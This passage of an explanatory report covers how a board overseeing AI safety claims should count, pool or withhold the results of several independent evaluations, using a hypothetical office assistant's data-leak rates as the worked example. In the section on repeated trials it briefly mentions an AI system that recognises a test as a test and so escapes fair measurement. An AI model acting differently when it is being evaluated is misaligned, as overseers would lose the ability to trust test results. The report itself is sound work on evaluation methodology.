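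The clearest evidence on hard and easy flaws comes from software security. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive AI models on the source code of eight software projects containing 95 known vulnerabilities. Each model searched four times. On average, a model found 54% of the vulnerabilities in its four searches, so if the models had missed vulnerabilities independently, the ten together should have missed almost nothing. Instead, all ten missed 11 of the vulnerabilities, and all ten found 21 others. Nine of the 11 missed by every model were in C code.

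Using different models helped only modestly. Four searches by the best model found 65 vulnerabilities, while one search by each of the four best models found an average of 68. Twelve searches split between three cheap models found 70, for about half the price of the best model's four. The true share of missed flaws is probably higher than these results suggest, because an AI system originally found all 95 vulnerabilities in the benchmark, so it couldn't include flaws that no AI had found.

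Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, avoided that problem by searching a real program whose flaws weren't public. They ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each and confirmed 265 security flaws. The most successful combination found 60.4% of them, and 14.3% were found by only one model. These percentages are also upper limits, since nobody knows how many flaws all 24 missed.

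Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that a benchmark contains only the harms its designers thought of. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts led a current open model to produce harms that English benchmarks miss. For those harms, d is zero for every team using the English benchmarks, so adding more such teams would not help find them.

### Deciding when to stop

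Choosing k in advance requires guessing d. The alternative is to keep testing until new kinds of failure become rare. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from the 1950s, gives the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests so far. If six kinds of failure had each appeared exactly once in 200 sessions with the office assistant, the chance that session 201 would show a new kind would be about 3%.

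A tester who checks this figure after every session and stops as soon as it looks good enough will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it. In a trial on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, since at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure at all.

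A cheap AI grader can reduce the number of verified labels needed. In one version of the method, Li and colleagues needed 896 instead of 3,045, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943 to make up for the grader's mistakes.

The limit applies to sessions like those in the test, or to a mix of tasks whose relation to real use is known. It suits ordinary use better than attacks, because nobody knows the mix of attacks that a system will face. It also depends on the number of sessions, not the number of evaluators. If one evaluator runs all 3,045 sessions with a grader that can't recognise some kind of leak, the count will miss every leak of that kind.

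### When similar evaluators reach their limit

None of these calculations allows for errors that every evaluator shares. The effective-number formula can be turned round to show how many evaluators, k, a board needs to get the information of E independent ones:

k = E(1 − ρ) / (1 − Eρ)

| Shared-error correlation (ρ) | Evaluators for E = 2 | Evaluators for E = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 |
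| 0.3 | 4 | 21 |
| 0.39 | 6 | Impossible |

At a correlation of 0.39, the value from Kohli's AI judges, six similar evaluators provide about as much information as two independent ones, and no number of them provides as much as three. A board that wants more information has to reduce the correlation between evaluators.

Hiring evaluators who use graders from different AI companies isn't enough, since this barely helped in Kohli's experiment. Anand similarly found that mixing model families did not reduce the number of judges needed, even though five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them. Changing the method of testing is more promising. One evaluator could run a fixed set of tasks, another could have people attack the system, and another could compare test results with records of real use. These evaluators would be less likely to miss the same failures,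 and the board could learn more about the system, but a combined figure could be harder to calculate because their results may not estimate the same quantity.

### Minimum numbers in other fields and in AI

Some fields have set a minimum number. ASTM, an international standards body, recommends at least six laboratories, and more if possible, for E691, its procedure for measuring how much laboratories differ when they run the same test on the same material. Its separate procedure for smaller studies, *Standard Practice for Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine Precision Estimates* (2023), warns that having fewer than six "will seriously reduce the value of precision estimates".

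The office assistant's results support that warning, since three of them narrow the true spread only to between about 4 and 51 points. Six results with the same standard deviation would narrow it to between about 5 and 20. Six is therefore a sensible minimum for learning how much evaluators disagree, but it doesn't guarantee a precise average. With a spread of 8.2 points, the average from six evaluators would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

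The US Food and Drug Administration long interpreted the legal requirement for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" as at least two trials, though a 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Repeating a trial protects against a lucky result. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two independent trials. Two evaluations of an AI system offer the same protection only if they don't share a faulty grader or a test that the system recognises as a test.

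Official AI guidance gives more attention to the number of tests than to the number of testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes that ran the joint exercises, has since published *Best Practice*, its advice for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends several trials per test item and a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. It sets no minimum number of evaluators. It covers only automated tests, and leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

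According to the same document, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. This requirement concerns the quality of each evaluation, so one evaluator could meet it by documenting its test well. The September accord between the White House and the AI companies provides for a single external auditor. A board that follows the accord exactly will have a k of one, which is too few to estimate τ or to check the auditor's grader against another.

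### The office assistant's next evaluations

For the leak rate, the board can't find 13 evaluators, let alone 260. It could instead ask the company to make two claims, one about users who accept a refusal and one about users who keep pressing, and ask A, B and C to test both. The board would learn the actual spread from their results. If it turned out to be about 3 points for each kind of user, four evaluators would give a margin of 5 points, so the board would need only one more.

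For the password claim, the board wants enough campaigns to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw like the one in the positive control. Two of three teams found that flaw, so d is about 67% and three campaigns would be enough. But the interval for d runs from 9% to 99%, and at 9% the board would need about 30 campaigns. The board should therefore have more teams attack the control before it pays for more campaigns on the real assistant. The control should also contain several flaws of different difficulty, because with only one the board can't tell whether teams are missing the harder ones.

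## Deciding whether to publish the combined figure or withhold it

The extra evaluations will take months, and the office assistant's customers want an answer now. The board could publish 11%, the average of the three leak rates, or it could publish only the separate results and explain why it isn't giving an average. As with its counting rules, it should write down how it will choose before the reports arrive.

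### Five tests, in order

The board should publish a combined figure only if it can answer yes to all of these questions:

1. Do the results concern the same claim and the same version of the system?
2. Are there enough effective evaluations for the purpose?
3. Do the results agree, or has someone explained why they differ and allowed for it?
4. Is the interval narrow enough that it could settle the claim?
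5. Will readers see every severe failure alongside the average?

One "no" is enough to withhold the figure. The board should answer the last question even if it has already decided to withhold, because it has to publish a severe failure either way.

The board should check claims and versions first because a mismatch changes how many evaluations there are to combine. It should leave a result for another version out of the calculation but still publish it, with the reason for excluding it. It should also keep results about different dangers separate. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety but calculated no pooled effect because the studies used different benchmarks, attack assumptions and graders. In their audit of ten models, they reported capability, behaviour and disclosure separately instead of as one safety score. The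 office assistant's leak rate and its password result should stay separate for the same reason.

The number of evaluations needed depends on the error the board can accept. The office assistant has three evaluations, equivalent to at most 2.5 independent ones. That is too few for an average accurate to within 5 points, which would take 13. The board could then look for evaluators who use different methods, or ask the company for a narrower claim.

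Disagreement between results takes the most judgement. Statisticians often describe it with I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain. For the office assistant, I² is 92%. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviewers, describes anything above 75% as considerable but warns that I² is very uncertain when there are few studies. It suggests first checking the data for errors. It also gives the option of not combining the results, since an average may mislead when results vary a lot, especially if they point in different directions. C's result is above the company's 10% limit and the other two are below it.

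Deeks and colleagues also distrust explanations thought of after seeing the results. Every study differs in some way, so a reviewer can always find a reason to drop an awkward one. The board suggested that C's simulated users were more persistent, but only after it had seen the gap. The transcripts support this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis until A, B and C have each tested both kinds of user. Three results are also far too few to find the cause statistically. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression, which relates results to features of the studies, when there are fewer than ten studies.

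If the explanation holds up, the board should usually publish one figure for each condition. It can average the conditions only if it knows how common each one is in real use. Suppose that A's 4% is the leak rate for users who accept a refusal and C's 20% is the rate for users who keep pressing. The overall rate is then

4% + 16 points × share of users who keep pressing

This reaches 10% when 37.5% of users keep pressing. Allowing for chance in both tests, and including D's tasks with A's, the break-even share could be from about 21% to 64%. The company could estimate the real share from its own logs, which would help the board judge the claim more than averaging the three evaluators' results would.

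The test of the interval should depend on its width, not on where it falls relative to the limit. If boards published averages only when the interval was clear of the limit, the public record would leave out the close ones. The office assistant's interval extends 20 points on either side of the average, so even an average of 0% with that margin couldn't have shown that the rate was below 10%. An interval from 8% to 12% would also leave the claim open, but it would be informative, so the board should publish it and say that the result is too close to call.

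An average can also hide severe failures. A leak rate counts a colleague's phone extension and the whole payroll file as one leak each. SimpleAudit, the testing software described in *When No Benchmark Exists*, scores each scenario from 0 (most severe failure) to 4 (safest result) and reports the share of zeros separately from the mean. An assistant that scores 4 in 95 scenarios out of 100 and 0 in the other five has a mean of 95 on a 100-point scale, while one that scores 3 in every scenario has a mean of 75 but never fails severely. When the software's developers compared two models for a Norwegian public agency, which one was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

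If a safety claim is about a rate, a board that finds a severe failure can still publish an average and report the failure alongside it. But one verified case refutes a claim that the failure never happens, so there is no reason to average the results.

### How medical reviewers withhold a figure

Medical reviewers who decide not to combine studies often still have to say whether a treatment works. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, has detailed rules for this. Bender (2025), in *Challenges and solution approaches for meta-analyses with very few studies*, lists the methods it uses:

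| Number of studies | IQWiG's method |
|---|---|
| 2 | Common-effect model |
| 3 or 4 | Bayesian random-effects model, compared with a summary in words |
| 5 or more | Random-effects model with the Hartung–Knapp correction |

IQWiG gives no pooled figure when the studies disagree too much or when there are too few data for the model it wants to use. It can still conclude that there is an effect if at least two estimates point in the same direction and together carry at least 80% of the weight. At least two studies must also be statistically significant, and the significant studies must carry at least half the weight. IQWiG calls the effect "clearly" conclusive if all of two or three studies are significant, and "moderately" conclusive if only two of three are. In such cases, Bender and colleagues explain, German drug law allows IQWiG to find that a drug has a proven added benefit of "nonquantifiable"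 extent.

An AI board could also withhold the combined figure and still give a verdict. In the earlier example, two evaluators found leak rates of 2% and 6%, each clearly below 10%, but their combined interval reached 29%. Under a rule like IQWiG's, the board could report that both evaluators found a rate below 10%, provided they didn't share a grader, and give no average.

The rule is inconclusive for the office assistant. A and B are both below the limit but account for only 69% of the random-effects weight, and only A's interval is entirely below 10%. The comparison with IQWiG is loose, though, because IQWiG wrote its rule for trials that compare a treatment with an alternative, not for comparing failure rates with a limit.

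Withholding the combined figure too often is a problem, and IQWiG has tried to reduce it. Until late 2024, it couldn't quantify the extent of a benefit in 23% of cases with three or four studies. With the Bayesian method, that share fell to 6%. Bender gives the example of three trials of sipuleucel-T, a prostate cancer treatment, all of which found significantly more fever in treated patients. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the risk ratio (the risk of fever with the treatment divided by the risk without it) ran from 0.70 to 11.92, which left open the possibility that the treatment reduced fever. The Bayesian interval ran from 1.66 to 3.77. IQWiG can use this method because it built its priors from its own meta-analyses from 2005 to 2021. Without such an archive, a board with three AI evaluations will probably have to withhold more often.

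Deeks and colleagues also worry that when three studies all show a benefit, the wide Hartung–Knapp interval could lead reviewers to dismiss a treatment that works. They suggest that the conventional interval might be preferable in that case, although it is probably too narrow.

For a claim that an AI system is safe, an interval that is too narrow is usually more dangerous than one that is too wide, because it could lead a board to approve a harmful system. But an interval that is too wide can mislead when every evaluator finds a problem. If three evaluators ran 200 tasks each and found leak rates of 18%, 25% and 45%, each result would be clearly above 10%, but the Hartung–Knapp interval for the average would run from about −5% to 64%. A board shouldn't call the safety claim undecided just because that interval includes 10%.

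Without a pooled figure, people are tempted to count votes, comparing the number of positive results with the number of negative ones. *Synthesising results when meta analysis does not make sense* (2017), guidance from Cochrane EPOC, a Cochrane group that reviews how health services work, advises against this. "Two of three evaluators found a leak rate below 10%" is such a count. It gives B's 9% and C's 20% one vote each, though chance could easily have pushed B's result above the limit and C's is twice the limit.

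### Minimum sizes in hospital ratings and official statistics

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services rates hospitals from one to five stars. According to its *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a hospital gets a rating only if it has at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety of care. Each measure must also meet its own minimum, such as a number of cases. In 2026, 3,203 hospitals qualified and 1,366 got no rating.

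Hospitals generally can't choose which measures CMS collects, so they can't reach the minimum by picking the ones they do well on. CMS has also started limiting the star ratings of hospitals with poor safety scores, so that a good average doesn't hide them. In 2026, hospitals in the worst quarter for safety could get no more than four stars, which affected 15 hospitals. From 2027, hospitals in that quarter will lose one star, unless they have only one.

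However, the cap applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. Of the 749 hospitals that qualified in exactly four groups, only 48 had that many, so the other 701 can't be capped, no matter how unsafe they are. An AI board should make sure that a missing test for severe failures never improves a system's standing in this way.

Official statisticians consider the width of the interval as well as the size of the sample when deciding whether to publish a figure. Under standards adopted in 2017, the US National Center for Health Statistics suppresses a percentage if the effective sample, corrected for clustering, is smaller than 30 people or if the 95% interval is at least 30 points wide. It applies a stricter rule to small percentages. The office assistant's interval, from −9% to 31%, is 40 points wide and would fail. The interval from pooling all 600 tasks, 8.5% to 13.5%, would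 pass because it ignores the differences between evaluators. A width rule therefore works only if the board has already chosen the right interval.

### What AI evaluators do when evidence is missing

R-BED, the proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, has a verdict for claims that the evidence can't settle. Each claim gets one of four:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is adequate for the versions and conditions tested. For a rate, the upper end of the interval must be no higher than a limit fixed before the test. |
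| Refuted | Sound evidence shows a violation. |
| Unresolved | The evidence is inadequate, or the upper end of the interval is above the limit. |
| Not applicable | Someone has documented why the claim doesn't apply. |

Srivastava writes that unresolved "is not synonymous with safe" and therefore rules out full deployment of a system while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved. The operator can run it under restrictions only if a tested control outside the model stops that harm from reaching people. Limiting the number of users isn't enough, so a developer gains little by leaving a question open. Srivastava has not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

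Evaluation Cards, the public database that supplied the earlier figures on how often published scores diverge, leaves a blank instead of an estimate where nobody has reported a result. The site gives no ranking or seal of approval. Its guide for policymakers says that missing results are worth reporting, for example that a model has no reported safety evaluations, but that readers should not treat a missing value as a low score.

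*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well an AI agent's developers have built in safeguards, on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". Failing a safeguard requirement lowers the level. If a requirement couldn't be checked, *AgentStripes* calls the level undetermined and gives a range. The lower end, which is used as the headline, assumes that the requirement failed, while the upper end ignores the requirement.

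Naik and colleagues tried the scale on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Eighteen got a level, and 12 were undetermined because the AI judges hadn't seen the files they needed. No agent could get more than two stripes, since higher levels require evidence from actual runs. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when they saw a different selection, only 11 of 22 did. Missing evidence can therefore change a grade even if the system hasn't changed. Naik and colleagues have not yet calibrated or validated the scale.

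The cautious figure to report from a range of failure rates is the highest, so the equivalent for the office assistant would be "it leaked data in up to 20% of tasks, depending on how persistent the users were".

Other graders give a mark even when there is little to assess. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, with each expert grading only some of the areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged across areas. Four companies got an F in risk assessment, where the institute says they offered little or nothing of substance to assess. For some companies' governance, the experts disagreed about what missing evidence meant. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. Readers can't see how far apart the grades were,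 because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. A low grade for missing evidence can be fair if the grade is partly for openness, and it gives companies a reason to disclose more. But failing to measure a system's leak rate doesn't raise it, so a board should leave that entry blank. The averages also look more precise than they are. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud came fifth and sixth with scores of 0.88 and 0.87, and one reviewer could reverse their order by raising one or two of Alibaba Cloud's grades one step.

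A board can also publish a count of the missing information. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a catalogue of AI agents found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields, with the gaps concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other systems. Of 13 agents with very high autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. These counts show readers where evidence is missing without suggesting what it would have shown.

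### What to publish instead

When a board withholds a combined figure, it should publish:

- every result, with the number of failures and trials, the interval, the version tested and the date
- who ran each evaluation, how, with what access, and who paid
- the range of results and any known reason for it
- each exclusion or merger, with the reason, and any commissioned test that is still unpublished
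- a verdict for each condition tested, and the reason for giving no average
- every verified severe failure
- the evidence that is still lacking, and what would change the verdict.

Naik and colleagues have similar rules for their own scale. They require a level to appear with its range, its date, the strength of the evidence and whether the assessor was the developer, a customer or an independent party. They write that "a bare stripe count is not a result". Developers can dispute a rating, and the report includes both the dispute and the answer. A board could adopt this dispute rule because it lets a developer object to a result without removing it.

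The funding entry needs detail because evaluators called "independent" can have very different relationships with the companies they evaluate. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about each outside evaluator's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on them. Its reviewers found that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited the independence of some external testing, and that other companies disclosed little about their evaluators' freedom to publish.

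For the office assistant, the board's table would look like this:

| Report | Leaks in 200 tasks | Leak rate and 95% interval | Simulated users | Paid by | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4% (1.3% to 6.7%) | Accept a refusal | The company | Counted |
| B | 18 | 9% (5.0% to 13.0%) | Some of each kind | The company | Counted |
| C | 40 | 20% (14.5% to 25.5%) | Keep pressing | A group of customers | Counted |
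| D | 8 | 4% (1.3% to 6.7%) | Accept a refusal | A research grant | Merged with A, whose scripts and grader it used |
| Developer | 4 | 2% (0.1% to 3.9%) | Not reported | The company | Shown but not counted |

The funding column shows that the two counted evaluators paid by the company found leak rates of 4% and 9%, while the one paid by customers found 20%. Funding and user behaviour vary together across these three evaluators, so the leak rates alone can't establish which one explains the difference. The transcripts suggest that it is user behaviour, but readers should be able to see that funding might explain it instead.

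The verdicts follow R-BED's rule, with the company's 10% limit as the threshold. For users who accept a refusal, the claim is supported, because A's and D's combined interval ends at 5.9%. For the mixture of users in B's test it is unresolved. For users who keep pressing it is refuted, because the whole of C's interval, from 14.5% to 25.5%, is above 10%. These verdicts apply only to the release that the evaluators tested. The board's summary could read:

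"Three outside evaluations found that the assistant leaked confidential data in 4%, 9% and 20% of tasks. The company's claim that the rate is below 10% held for simulated users who accepted a refusal, but not for those who kept asking. We give no average because it would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. In a separate test, one of four expert campaigns obtained a password."

Under "evidence still lacking", the board would list the share of real users who keep pressing, a second evaluation with persistent users, a comparison of test results with records of real use, and any test of a version where the company has fixed the password flaw.

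### Objections to withholding

Readers may average 4, 9 and 20 themselves, and some journalists probably will. The board can't prevent this, but it can offer a more useful summary that is just as easy to quote, and say how uncertain the 11% average is. Many readers don't need an average. For example, a customer whose staff tend to argue with software can look at C's result. Similarly, when CMS doesn't rate a hospital, patients can still look up its results on any measure that meets the minimum for that measure.

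A fixed minimum is somewhat arbitrary, as the hospital ratings show. In 2026, 89 hospitals qualified for stars only because CMS had added a mortality measure, and 12 lost their stars because it had retired two other measures. Hospitals could gain or lose stars this way without changing how they treated patients.

The board can make its minimum less arbitrary by deriving it from the error it can accept, which will give different minimums for different purposes. It can also avoid a sharp cut-off, as IQWiG does by changing its method as the number of studies grows. Some arbitrariness will remain, but if the board decides case by case instead, the decision will be made by people who have already seen the results and may want a particular answer.

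Developers could also commission friendly tests to reach the minimum. Suppose the company hires more evaluators whose simulated users give up at once, and each of them finds a leak rate of 2%. The Hartung–Knapp calculation, with equal weights, gives:

| Results combined | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 11% | −9% to 31% |
| With three friendly tests | 6.5% | −1% to 14% |
| With six friendly tests | 5% | 0.3% to 9.7% |
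| With six friendly tests merged into one | 8.75% | −4% to 22% |

Six easy tests would put the whole interval below 10% without changing C's result. Requiring a minimum number of reports can't prevent this, and a high minimum would encourage it. It is better to merge evaluators who share tasks or graders before counting them, as in the last row. The board should also check the disagreement before it looks at the interval, since C's 20% would still need an explanation. It helps if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators, and if the published list includes every test the developer commissioned. Separate but equally easy tests would be harder to catch, so the board should compare the test conditions with real use.

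A company could try to hide bad news by withholding the combined figure. If it expected a figure of 25%, for example, it could claim that the evaluators disagreed too much for their results to be combined. But the procedure allows a board to withhold only the average. C's result, the verified password leak and the verdicts remain public, and they would be worse for the company than the average. This protection fails if the developer can block the separate reports, so the board should secure the right to publish them before testing starts. It should also apply the same rules to good and bad averages, and publish the rules with the results so that readers can check that it did.

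The hardest problem is that developers may replace a model before enough people have tested it. Naik and colleagues let a result lapse with each new release of an agent, and reassess any result older than twelve months before they reuse it. If every change to the office assistant cancelled all the earlier evaluations, a board might never have enough to combine. Srivastava proposes a less drastic rule, under which the effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the part that changed:

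| How much the evidence relies on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Hardly at all | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the company replaced the model inside the office assistant, all three leak results would be invalid and the claim would return to unresolved. If it made a minor change to a password filter that the leak tests hardly relied on, the results would stand. Srivastava offers the table as illustrative defaults, and it doesn't cover the cumulative effect of many small patches. An organisation that uses the table needs its own limit on how many patches it will accept before retesting.

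Even so, a product that changes quickly may never have enough evaluations for a reliable average. Instead of publishing a weak one, the board could ask the same evaluators to run the same tests on each new version. This would show whether the assistant is getting better or worse, even if its exact leak rate remains uncertain. The board could also record how much the evaluators disagree each time. After enough versions, it could use those records to build a prior for τ, as IQWiG did from its own past reviews, and could then learn more from three evaluations than it can now.
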